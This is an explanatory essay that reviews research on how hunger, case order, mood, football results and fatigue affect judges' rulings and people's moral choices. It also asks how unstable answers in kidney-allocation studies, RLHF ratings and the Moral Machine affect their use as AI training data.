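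This ordering would lower the success rate at the end of a session even if the judge never tired. But it could not produce the whole pattern on its own. If every early prisoner had a lawyer and every late one had none, the rate would drop 20 points, from 35 to 15 percent, which is less than half of even the 45-point version of the fall. Lawyers who put their best cases first could add to the drop, but the critics only suspected this and did not estimate the size of the effect.

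Danziger and colleagues replied that case order and meal breaks still predicted the rulings after accounting for legal representation. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, finds the reply inconclusive. The team did not report whether the effect had shrunk, and they could check the prisoners' prison of origin for only five of the 50 days.

### A judge who watches the clock

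Glöckner (2016) used a simulation in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* to show that a judge could produce a similar pattern without being tired. Suppose a judge likes to stop for a break after about an hour. If the next case looks long, she takes the break first. Favourable rulings take longer, so the cases she puts off are more often the ones she will grant.

Glöckner generated 10,000 cases in random order, of which 36 percent merited a favourable ruling, and gave them the average lengths from the Israeli data. His judge had 60 minutes per session. With five minutes left, 12 percent of the favourable cases were short enough to fit, compared with 46 percent of the unfavourable ones. The share of favourable rulings among the cases that fit is then:

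(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 0.13

Only 13 percent of the rulings at that point would be favourable, even though 36 percent of all the cases merit a favourable ruling. The postponed cases would open the next session and raise the rate there to about 45 percent. The rate would change in this way even though the judge would decide each case the same way at any hour.

If this is what happened in Israel, the individual rulings are sound and only their order is unusual. A developer who threw out the rulings from just before lunch, believing that hunger had distorted them, would be discarding sound refusals.

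The explanation has gaps, and Glöckner lists several himself. The real rate at the start of a session was 65 percent, well above his figure of 45 percent. It was also high first thing in the morning, when the judge is unlikely to have had a case left over from the day before. The explanation also requires the judge to know how long each case will take. Glöckner's published program gives her the exact length, but Danziger and colleagues say that judges learned the details only when the prisoner appeared. A thick file or a talkative lawyer might give a rough clue.

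When Glöckner removed the foresight, the pattern disappeared. A weaker version, with a fall of about 15 points, returned once he made successive rulings slightly similar and left out the last 5 percent of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done in their graph. A session that stops when time runs out tends to stop on a long case, and long cases are more often favourable, so cutting the last ones removes too many favourable rulings. He concluded that time management and this trimming could account for between 15 and 45 points of the fall.

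The upper end of that range may be too high. In the version behind the 13 percent figure, Glöckner gave case lengths a standard deviation of 2 minutes, rather than the real value of about 5, to avoid generating negative times. He reported a similar overall pattern in another version, which used skewed times that vary more realistically. But the same calculation with those settings gives a favourable share of 28 percent with five minutes left, so the fall before the break should be less steep.

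Glöckner's other objection is that the effect is too big for its supposed cause. Psychologists often express a difference in standard deviations, written d, and by convention a d of 0.8 is large. A fall from 65 to 5 percent corresponds to a d of 1.96. When 23 laboratories tested the theory that mental effort depletes people, with 2,142 participants, they found a d of 0.04, which they could not distinguish from zero. The psychologist Daniel Lakens, whom Chatziathanasiou quotes, remarked that if hunger had effects on this scale, society would fall into "minor chaos every day at 11:45". A morning of parole hearings is surely more tiring than a short laboratory task, but it is hard to believe that this explains so large a gap.

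### New rulings from the same setting

Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed more data in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, a discussion paper covering 804 rulings from 82 days in 2005, 2006 and 2008. It is not an independent replication, because two of its four authors worked on the original study. The parole rate again fell over a session, from 60 percent to around 30 percent. With other characteristics held constant, each later position lowered a prisoner's chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points (standard error 0.3).

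Meier and colleagues suggest that they found a smaller fall than the original study did because they kept the last cases of each session. Another reason may be that they left out postponed cases, which the original study counted as refusals. Postponements became more common later in a session, so counting them as refusals makes the fall steeper.

The new data support one of Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's points, that prisoners without a lawyer tended to come later. The first three prisoners in a session were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than those who followed, and prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole. Multiplying the two (0.17 × 18) gives about 3 points, so representation explains only a small part of the difference between early and late cases. The team reached the same conclusion when they analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately.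 They also accounted for how many cases each lawyer handled, but that doesn't show whether lawyers put their best clients first.

They then tested Glöckner's explanation. If judges save long cases for after the break, cases early in a session should last longer. The team found no such trend, with an estimated change of 0.04 minutes per position. But the standard error was 0.16, so cases could still have become shorter by about a quarter of a minute per position, which adds up over a session of ten. They also ran a better test, dropping the first three or the last three cases of each session, where postponing cases should matter most. The fall became smaller but remained sizeable.

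Prisoners who appeared later were also more likely to return to prison, by about one percentage point per position. Meier and colleagues infer that refusing parole makes people more likely to reoffend. If they are right, the judges' late-session harshness did harm. However, the same trend would appear if riskier prisoners came later for some reason not recorded in the files. The team compared 12 characteristics and found that only legal representation varied with position, which makes that explanation less likely, but they had no transcripts of the hearings.

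The pattern is probably real and closer to 30 points than to 65, but its cause is unknown. Judges also do not always become harsher over a long sequence of cases. Meier and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Plonsky and co-authors in which asylum judges, who decided up to five cases a day, were less likely to grant asylum to earlier applicants than to later ones.

### Hungry judges as an argument for AI

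The parole study has become a standard argument for using AI in courts. Chatziathanasiou found more than 1,400 citations of it by October 2021 and lists scholarly articles, policy papers and opinion pieces on AI that rely on it. These writers typically concede that an algorithm may be biased but argue that a judge's rulings depend on when the judge last ate.

Chatziathanasiou objects that this skews the comparison. If Israel had handed parole decisions to an algorithm because of the study, and the effect doesn't exist, the country would have taken on the algorithm's risks without solving any problem. Exaggerating the failings of judges also reduces public trust in the courts. Far-right populists in Germany have already used the finding about hungry judges to demand a "diet" of less money for the judiciary and harsher sentences for criminals.

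He goes too far when he concludes that there is no hungry-judge effect. The criticisms he reviews show only that the original study didn't establish one, and Glöckner wrote that his simulations explained the findings only in part. But the argument for AI is weak even if the effect is real. Software doesn't get hungry, but if it learns from judges' past rulings, it can still reproduce any effect hunger had on those rulings.

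### Football and the weather

Football results provide a cleaner test than meal breaks because the strength of an asylum claim doesn't affect who wins. Chen and Loecher (2025), in *Mood and the malleability of moral reasoning*, studied 1.5 million decisions by American judges over three decades. Immigration judges granted 1.4 percentage points more asylum petitions on the day after their city's professional football team won than on the day after a loss. After a win, federal district judges, who sentence criminals, imposed prison 0.6 percentage points less often and gave probation sentences that were 5 percent longer. Bad weather had the opposite effect to a win.

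An extra 1.4 percentage points means 14 more grants for every 1,000 petitions. This is far smaller than the difference in the parole figures, but it matters to those 14 people. The football effect was mostly seen among applicants without a lawyer. Perhaps a lawyer's prepared argument leaves less room for a judge's mood to affect the decision, although people without lawyers may also have more borderline cases.

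A win cheers up the whole city, so the decisions might have changed because lawyers argued better or applicants spoke with more confidence. Chen and Loecher checked this by looking at where the district judges were born. The effect appeared only among those born in the state where they now lived, who presumably cared more about the local team. A lawyer's mood after a match shouldn't depend on the judge's birthplace, so this result suggests that the change came from the judges themselves.

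The check is clever but has limits. It concerns sentencing, whereas the larger 1.4-point effect comes from asylum cases. Finding an effect in one group of judges but not another doesn't prove that the groups differ, especially when the effect is this small. The football score is also only a proxy for mood, and a judge whose team won may have lost sleep as well.

Chen and Loecher also trained random forests to predict how sentences would compare with the official guidelines. Details of the crime were useful predictors, as they should be, but so were the day's temperature and the football scores.

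The evidence on weather is more contested. Meier and colleagues cite research by Heyes and Saberian that found judges less lenient on hot days. Chatziathanasiou cites a comment by the legal scholar Holger Spamann titled *No, Judges Are Not Influenced by Outdoor Temperature (or Other Weather)*. Researchers can define bad weather in many ways, such as by temperature, rain, cloud or wind, which gives them more chances to find a pattern by accident. They have fewer such choices with a football match.

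### Tired voters, judges and nurses

Some evidence for decision fatigue comes from outside the parole boards. Meier and colleagues cite Augenblick and Nicholson, who found that voters became more likely to choose the status quo as they moved down a long ballot. They also cite Cho and co-authors, who used the change to daylight saving time to show that judges rule more harshly when they are short of sleep. The clocks change on a date unrelated to the cases, so this is a better design than comparing cases before and after lunch. But a judge who has slept badly is tired in a different way from one who has made twenty decisions in a row.

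Nurses on telephone helplines are a good group for testing the effect of repeated decisions because they take one call after another, usually whichever comes next, and decide each time how urgently the caller needs care. Allan and colleagues reported in 2019 that nurses in Scotland became more likely to send callers for same-day care as they took more calls since their last break. That choice is cautious, but also easy, because someone else then examines the patient.

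A 2025 registered report on Swedish triage nurses found no such effect. In a registered report, researchers submit their hypotheses and methods to a journal before they know the results, and the journal commits to publishing whatever they find. Because researchers can't try several analyses and present only the one that worked, or leave a disappointing result unpublished, the Swedish result carries more weight than an ordinary null finding.

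Both results may be right for their own helplines. Nurses who follow strict on-screen questions have less room to vary their decisions than nurses who rely on their own judgment, and nurses who take frequent breaks may never get tired enough for their decisions to change. Still, a developer who has only the Scottish result shouldn't assume that late calls in another service are contaminated. If that service logs the times of calls and breaks, the developer can easily check whether urgency scores rise with the number of calls since a break.

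### Happy music and moral dilemmas

Court records can suggest that a mood changed a decision, but they don't show which consideration the judge gave less weight to. Experiments with moral dilemmas can go further. In the usual dilemma, participants say whether it would be acceptable to kill one person to save several others. If a cheerful participant says yes, that one answer doesn't show whether they care more about the number of lives, care less about the rule against killing, or are just readier to act in general.

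Researchers use the CNI model to separate three influences on responses to moral dilemmas: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N), and a general preference for inaction (I). Participants respond to several versions of each dilemma, which vary in whether acting does more good than harm and whether a norm forbids the action, such as killing someone, or requires it, such as rescuing someone.

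The model treats each answer as the result of up to three steps:

1. With probability C, the person does whatever has the better consequences.
2. If not, then with probability N the person does what the norm says.
3. If neither applies, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I.

The chance that the person acts in each version follows from these steps:

| | Benefits exceed costs | Costs exceed benefits |
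| --- | --- | --- |
| Norm forbids acting | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| Norm requires acting | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |

Suppose, as an invented example, that someone has C = 0.3, N = 0.5 and I = 0.5. When the norm forbids acting but the benefits of acting outweigh the harms, the chance of acting is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 48 percent. If a good mood lowers N to 0.3, the chance rises to about 55 percent. In a study that used only the standard dilemma, this rise would look like a greater concern for consequences.

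The pattern across all four versions distinguishes a fall in N from a greater readiness to act or a greater concern for consequences. When the norm requires acting and the costs are greater, the same fall in N lowers the chance of acting from about 53 to 46 percent. Greater readiness to act would have raised that chance in both versions, while greater concern for consequences would have lowered it whenever the costs were greater, whatever the norm.

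Gawronski and colleagues (2018) applied the model in *Effects of Incidental Emotions on Moral Dilemma Judgments*. Participants put in a happy mood, for instance with cheerful music, responded less to norms. Their sensitivity to consequences and preference for inaction did not clearly change. Sadness and anger had no clear effect on any of the three measures.

This supports the idea that a good mood weakens the influence of norms, and it counts against the claim that any strong feeling distorts moral judgment. Random assignment also rules out the case-order problem in the parole study. However, the dilemmas are invented and nobody suffers for a wrong answer. The model also assumes that people consider consequences before norms, which is convenient for the equations but may not be how people think.

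Moral judgments collected as training data from people in a good mood could make those people seem less committed to rules than they are. A developer who used only the standard dilemma would probably mistake this effect of mood for a principled preference for the greater good.

### Disgust and moral judgment

Disgust once seemed a clearer example of incidental emotion than happiness. *Disgust as Embodied Moral Judgment* (Schnall, Haidt and colleagues, 2008) found that disgust from triggers such as a foul smell or a filthy desk made people judge others' wrongdoing more severely, especially if they paid close attention to their own bodily sensations. *A Bad Taste in the Mouth* (Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz, 2011) reported a similar result with a bitter drink. As with the cheerful judge, the explanation was that participants mistook their disgust at the drink for disgust at the behaviour.

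Later work has been much less favourable. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled the published and unpublished experiments they could find and found an average d of only 0.11. Journals are more likely to print positive results, which inflates such averages, and the effect nearly disappeared when Landy and Goodwin corrected for this. Experiments with tastes and smells still seemed to show a larger effect, but when Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) repeated the bitter-drink experiment in several laboratories, they found no sign that the drink made judgments harsher.

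Incidental disgust probably has little or no effect on moral judgment. Integral disgust is a response to the act being judged, as when someone feels sick on reading about cruelty, and these experiments give no reason to discard that person's answer.

### Ranking the effects

Converting the effects to d makes them easier to compare. The fall from 60 to 30 percent in the newer parole figures is a d of about 0.7. The effect of football results on asylum decisions is a d between 0.03 and 0.05 for any grant rate from 20 to 80 percent. The comparison is rough because the parole figure compares the start and end of a session, while the football figure compares all the days after a win with all the days after a loss.

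The table puts the best-supported effect first.

| Effect | Size | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Football results on judges | Very small: 1.4 points on asylum grants | Good. The sample is huge and match results don't depend on the cases, but nobody measured mood |
| Position in a parole session | Large: about 30 points in the newer rulings | Fair for the pattern, weak for hunger or tiredness as its cause |
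| Happy mood on response to norms | Uncertain outside the laboratory | Fair. The researchers assigned moods at random, but the dilemmas were invented |
| Repeated decisions on nurses | Small or none | Conflicting, and the study with the stricter design found nothing |
| Incidental disgust on moral judgment | Close to zero | Poor for any effect, after a meta-analysis and a failed replication |

The parole effect is by far the largest. Even if case order and time management explained half of the 30 points, the remaining 15 would be about ten times the football effect. But the football effect is safer to cite as evidence that something outside a case can change a judge's decision.

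## Different answers to the same question

Researchers who study judges rarely see the same case decided twice, but survey researchers can ask the same person the same question again. Most surveys that collect moral judgments for AI systems include each question only once, so they don't show whether a person would give the same answer a week later.

Suppose 100 people choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and 53 choose Patient A. This split could arise because people disagree about what matters, with 53 firmly favouring A and 47 firmly favouring B. It could also arise if nobody has a settled view and all 100 choose more or less at random, in which case there is hardly any preference to learn.

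Response stability is the share of times that a person gives their most frequent answer to a repeated question. Someone who sees the same pair of patients ten times and chooses Patient A eight times has a stability of 80 percent. With two options, stability can't fall below 50 percent. Someone who tossed a coin each time would average about 62 percent over ten answers, because one side usually comes up more often than the other. A stability of 80 percent is therefore only about halfway between guessing and perfect consistency.

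If a person answers the same question ten times and gives eight As and two Bs, two of those answers picked at random will differ 36 percent of the time, even though only 20 percent of them are Bs. Ten answers form 45 possible pairs, and 16 of those pairs (8 × 2) contain one A and one B.

### Choosing who gets the kidney

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how consistently people chose between kidney patients when asked the same question again. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, and invited them to up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of invented patients. The same six pairs appeared in every session, and twice per session in the second study. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of the facts about them to make a pair harder to recognise. The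 results cover the people who answered at least half of the questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

One of the repeated pairs in the second study was a hard choice:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years of life gained from the transplant | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly hours of work after the transplant | 20 | 40 |
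| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

Participants chose Patient A 52.9 percent of the time, and their average stability was 86.4 percent. Based on the average and spread of the stability scores, two answers from the same participant would differ about 20 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for answers from two different participants. The near-even split therefore came mostly from disagreement between participants, though a good part of it came from participants changing their own answers.

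Answers were about 99 percent stable on the easy pairs, where almost everyone favoured the same patient. On the controversial pairs, people changed their answers about 10 to 18 percent of the time, according to the paper's abstract. The range in its tables is 10 to 14 percent for the four pairs that really divided participants. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

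A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found much the same. It started with 1,410 participants and reported on the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions, usually about two days apart. It described each patient by eight facts, including past violent crimes and drinking habits, and again showed six repeated pairs twice per session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair, compared with about 35 percent if they had guessed.

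All the participants were lay people, and the patients were hypothetical. Transplant doctors might answer more consistently because they have rules and experience to guide them, or less consistently because they know what losing a kidney means for a patient. Both studies also lost many participants. People who stay in a study are probably more conscientious than those who quit, so ordinary one-time surveys may contain more unstable answers than these figures suggest.

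### Why people changed their answers

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people answered the same question differently. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2 percent of the time. Answers that departed from a person's usual choice also took longer, averaging 13.7 seconds on the pair above, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. Having many facts to compare doesn't explain the changes either. The patients in one easy pair differed on all five facts, yet participants' answers were 99 percent stable.

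The best predictor was how close the choice seemed to be for that person. To estimate this, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of learning from pairwise comparisons. It gives each patient a priority score by multiplying every fact by the weight the person seems to put on it and adding up the results. The chance of choosing a patient then depends on the gap between the two scores:

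Pr(choose A) = logistic(score of A − score of B)

If A's score is higher by 3, the person chooses A 95 percent of the time. If it is higher by only 0.2, they choose A 55 percent of the time. As this model suggests, participants' answers were more stable on the controversial pairs with a wider gap between the two scores, with a correlation of 0.43.

A person can give different answers without changing how they weigh the facts. Someone who thinks two patients have equal claims can choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without contradiction. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients will care which of them is chosen. A training set that contains only Monday's answer makes a tie look like a preference.

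Shuffling the facts may also have caused some of the changes. A participant who pays most attention to the first line would sometimes switch her answer when a different fact came first, even if her views and mood were the same as the day before. Almost everyone would agree that the order of the facts shouldn't matter, so these switches would contaminate the data without reflecting a change in the participant over time.

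Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, distinguish response noise, where people waver on close calls, from preference noise, where the weights they give to each feature vary. They simulated people of both kinds and tested methods that choose each question to be as informative as possible. With response noise, one of these methods learned people's preferences faster than random questions did. With preference noise, it kept this advantage only when the noise was small. When the simulated people changed their preferences drastically and each case had many features, the chosen questions worked no better than random ones, and sometimes worse. A developer therefore needs to know which kind of noise is present, and counting changed answers doesn't show that.

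### Changes in how people weigh the facts

Researchers can test whether the weights change by fitting a separate model to each session's answers and checking whether the models make the same predictions. For the second study, Boerstler and colleagues compared such models on all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. Models from different sessions of the same person made the same prediction for 79.6 percent of the pairs.

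Part of the disagreement must come from the modelling, since 60 answers give only a rough picture of how someone decides. The researchers therefore invented a decision-maker who applied a series of fixed rules, starting with time on the waiting list, followed by dependents. Models trained on this decision-maker's answers agreed 88.6 percent of the time. The researchers take the nine-point difference from real participants' models as evidence that real people change how they decide. However, the invented decision-maker never wavered on close calls. Real people would waver even if their weights were fixed, and this would make their session models differ more. Close calls could explain the entire difference. A fairer comparison would use a simulated person who has fixed weights but wavers as often as real participants do.

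The researchers were also surprised that people seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with others, since models of different people agreed on 73.4 percent of pairs. But each of those models used all of a person's sessions, which should make it more accurate than a model of one session. Many of the 5.76 million pairs also have an obvious answer that everyone agrees on. On the hard pair in the table, people agreed with themselves much more than with each other.

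Keswani and colleagues corrected for chance agreement with a measure that they call model stability:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the models from two sessions agree on 85 percent of pairs, and chance alone would produce 50 percent, model stability is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. In the data, stability fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12, so time accounted for little more than 1 percent of the variation. If people were gradually revising their principles, sessions a week apart should differ noticeably more than sessions two days apart. The weak trend suggests that most of the instability was day-to-day wavering, at least over these two weeks. Views could drift more over several years.

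### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues then split their 404 participants at the median twice, once by the stability of their answers to the repeated pairs and once by the stability of the models fitted to their sessions.

| | More stable models | Less stable models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More stable answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Less stable answers | 55 people | 153 people |

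Most people fell on the same side of both medians. The 55 people with less stable answers but more stable models seem to have weighed many facts much the same way each time but changed their answers on particular pairs. The 153 who were less stable on both measures also used many facts, but gave them different weights in different sessions. They answered faster than the group of 55, so they may have thought less about each case.

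The paper reports that in the group of 153, changes in the weights accumulated strongly over the sessions, with a correlation of 0.74. Part of this result is automatic, because the measure adds up the squared changes between consecutive sessions. It can only stay the same or grow, even if someone's weights move back and forth with no net change. A more informative result is that the total grew more in this group than in the others.

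The researchers next tested how well software could predict each group's choices. One type of model learned from 80 percent of a single participant's answers and predicted the rest. It used a neural network to give each patient a priority score and predicted that the participant would choose the patient with the higher score. Its error rate was 0.16 higher for the least stable group than for the most stable, or 16 more wrong predictions per 100 choices. The team also trained one language model, GPT-2, on half of everyone's answers pooled together. The gap between those two groups was only 0.05 for this model, but it made more errors than the individual models in every group. Its gap was smaller because it also predicted the stable participants' choices poorly.

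Some of the 0.16 was unavoidable. If someone gives their usual answer to a hard question 80 percent of the time, even a perfect model will be wrong 20 percent of the time. A higher error rate therefore doesn't prove that the software has modeled the person's values incorrectly.

The number of sessions each person attended may also matter. The published formula for dividing participants by model stability adds up the agreement between consecutive sessions, so someone with three sessions has two figures to add and someone with five has four. Unless the team adjusted for this, people who attended fewer sessions were more likely to count as unstable. Their individual models also had fewer answers to learn from.

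Another result suggests that some changes in weighing did last. When the researchers trained an individual model on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors for the least stable group increased as more questions went by, for three of the four training sessions. If people had only wavered, the model would have been wrong just as often the next day as a week later.

### Learning, fatigue or whim

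A changed answer is moral learning if the person would, on reflection, endorse the reason for the change. Suppose a participant ignores waiting time at first, but after twenty comparisons realises that a patient who has waited seven years has already lost more than one who has waited a year, and starts taking waiting time into account. Her later answers express her principles better than her earlier ones. If she changes because she is tired of reading eight facts per patient, or because she feels harsher than yesterday for no reason, her later answers are worse.

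Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tried to find out how often people change for a reason. They asked 288 people twice, about a week apart, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six dilemmas. After another 6 to 8 days, 241 of them answered a third time. Participants used a seven-point scale from "definitely should" to "definitely should not". Between the first two rounds, an average of 14 percent of judgments crossed the midpoint, ranging from 8 to 20 percent across the dilemmas. Of the participants, 46 percent never crossed it. Because this range counts changes between two particular answers, the roughly 20 percent for the hard pair of patients is a better comparison than the similar-looking kidney figures.

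Although the dilemmas are extreme, people's answers to them may be no less stable than other moral judgments. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that answers to two general moral questionnaires were about as stable as answers to the dilemmas.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs of reasoned change in three ways. If people had found good reasons, their new judgments should mostly have lasted, but those who crossed the midpoint once were more likely to cross it again a week later. If reflection caused the changes, reflective people should have changed more often, but scores on three tests of thinking style hardly predicted who changed. Finally, participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals.

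None of these tests is conclusive. People are often wrong about why they changed their minds, one of the thinking tests was unreliable, and a person seriously working through a dilemma might change position twice. But if most of the changes had come from reasons, at least one test should have shown it, so reasoned change was probably the exception. The other changes weren't necessarily caused by mood or tiredness. Nobody measured participants' moods in this study or in the kidney studies, and only experiments that manipulate mood can show how much it contributes.

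The kidney participants who came to rely on fewer facts are harder to interpret. Keswani and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly a person's choices depended on the eight facts. Entropy is 0 if one fact decides everything and about 2.08 if all eight count equally. In the two groups with more stable answers, entropy fell over the sessions as people relied more on the fact that already mattered most to them.

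The researchers give two explanations. Participants may have grown mentally tired and saved effort by looking only at the main fact. Or they may have started without a complete view and formed one by making choices, as people often do with unfamiliar questions. A developer should prefer the early answers if the first explanation is right, and the late ones if the second is. Suppose Patient A would gain more years of life and Patient B has more children to support. If a participant chose B in the first session and A in the last, the developer's choice of explanation would determine which patient gets the kidney.

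Sessions took about 22 minutes and were usually almost two days apart, so participants should have recovered from ordinary tiredness between them. But boredom with the whole study could have carried over from one session to the next, and it would produce the same steady simplification as learning.

The participants' own accounts slightly suggest otherwise. Keswani and colleagues asked those who had completed all five sessions how much each fact had influenced them. People in the groups with more stable answers rated more facts as important than their choices showed. If they had decided that the other facts were irrelevant, they should have rated them lower. But the difference between groups was only borderline significant, and it did not appear when participants ranked the facts or described their strategy. People may also claim to have considered everything because it sounds fairer.

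People's choices can help narrow down why their way of deciding changed, but can't show whether the change was legitimate. A change that lasts is unlikely to be a whim, and one that disappears after a rest looks like tiredness. But bored people and people who have learned something can make exactly the same choices. The two groups differ in whether they would stand by the simpler way of deciding, and somebody has to ask them to find out. Keswani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and call for data on people's reasons as well as their choices.

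### Answers without a preference behind them

Sometimes people's answers change because they have no real view on the question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies a finding from survey research to the ratings that developers use to train chatbots. In 1964 Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, many of their answers were essentially random. People give such answers, which researchers call non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

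In PRISM, a collection of chatbot ratings on a 100-point scale, one person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the second case differently because a neutral answer can seem either balanced or evasive, and the person may have read it differently each time. Of 44 cases where someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, they classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot.

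Those figures don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for their inconsistency. They also judged from the content whether a real preference was plausible. That judgment is easy to make about greetings, but a developer loses little by misreading someone's taste in them.

In a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of chatbot replies that they had more reason to care about, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. When the first preference was only slight, they did so in 17 of 29, which is not distinguishable from chance. The team then tested its models only on the clear preferences. This removes a lot of noise, but it also removes the close calls, which Boerstler and colleagues note are the most informative about where a person's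 judgment changes.

Leaving out inconsistent people carries a different risk because it may favour severe raters over careful ones. In a second data set, where people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent raters gave scores about 13 points higher. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6 percent of the requests. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is not just random scatter around a shared view. That may be right, but the scale could explain part of the pattern, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

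Consistent answers can also measure the wrong thing. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would score well on a repeat test, but a developer who pooled their ratings would be mixing answers to two questions. A repeat test would also miss a stable bias, like the triage officer's eight-point penalty for women with chest pain.

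## Moral choices recorded in simulations

Some moral decisions hardly ever come up in real life. Most drivers never have to choose between hitting a pedestrian and hitting a wall, and nobody could stage that choice on a real road. The few drivers who do face it seldom leave a usable record, because some die and the survivors may not have realised that they had a choice (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, *The Moral Machine Experiment*, 2018). Designers who want data on such cases therefore use simulations, which range from drawings on a web page to a full-size car facing a wall of screens.

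A moral choice recorded in a simulation should match both what the person would really do and what they would endorse on reflection. Engineers who train software on pilots' flight simulator sessions mainly need the sessions to match how the pilots would really fly. That isn't enough for a moral decision, because a driver who jerks the wheel to the right in every emergency, both in the simulator and on the road, may not believe that whoever is standing on the right ought to be hit.

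A more lifelike simulation brings back the panic and reflexes of a real crash. This helps to predict drivers' behaviour, but it can make the recorded choices a worse guide to their considered judgement, because drivers would be most likely to disown choices made in panic or by reflex.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website that asks people what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and someone is bound to die. It opened in June 2016, and Awad and colleagues analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma shows two outcomes in drawings, and the user clicks on the one they prefer. In one example, the car can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside it.

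A session contains 13 dilemmas, one of them entirely random. The other 12 cover six contrasts, with two dilemmas each: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. The software also randomly varies whether the car has to swerve, whether one of the groups is inside it, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Because all these factors vary at once, the researchers can estimate the influence of each by averaging over the others.

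Users most strongly favoured humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the old. Since one group always survives when a dilemma sets young against old, users spared the young about 75 percent of the time and the old about 25 percent. Users also tended to spare women, athletes and executives, but less strongly.

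These priorities varied between countries. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in a group of countries that includes Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and stronger in one that includes Latin America and France. Users in countries with more economic inequality distinguished more between characters of high and low status (rank correlation 0.41). Awad and his co-authors suggest that people who see inequality every day may absorb it into their moral preferences. Their recorded choices are contaminated if they would reject social status as a reason for letting someone die.

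The data set is so large that its averages are very precise, with a standard error of 0.0008 for age. But even 40 million clicks would not average out a bias that most users share. The sample also consists of people who chose to play, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat it as conclusive evidence of what a society wants.

Researchers also cannot use the site to measure how stable a user's responses are, because it draws its dilemmas from about 26 million possibilities and the user will almost never see the same one twice.

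*Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* cites two other teams, led by Noothigattu and by Kim, that have used these clicks to build models of moral preference. Researchers don't usually propose installing the results in cars. *How does the method change what we measure?*, which compares virtual reality with written surveys, says that such studies can inform the debate but are not meant as a blueprint. Even for that purpose, the clicks are useful only if they express something the users believe.

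### When equal treatment is not an option

The Moral Machine doesn't let users answer that a person's age or sex shouldn't matter. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested the effect of adding that option by asking 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how to program self-driving cars. About half had to choose which group to save, as on the Moral Machine. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally. Among those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 percent saved the women. When equal treatment was available, 97.9 percent chose it.

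The two results are compatible. Someone who thinks that sex is irrelevant still has to click on one of the options, and a slight leaning, such as a memory of "women and children first", is enough to decide which. If most people share that leaning, their forced choices together look like a strong preference. The clicks don't record how strongly each person felt, so a model trained on them can't distinguish a slight leaning from a conviction.

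Awad and his co-authors replied to Bigman and Gray in the same issue of Nature. They objected that the first two options described killing people, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally, which sounds nicer. The third could just as accurately have said that the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording in a second study, where the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted it to ignore gender (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and status (84.7 percent). But on half of the questions, support for equal treatment was at least 16 percentage points lower than with the first wording, and 53.1 percent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. The wording affected the answers, but it can't explain away the result for gender.

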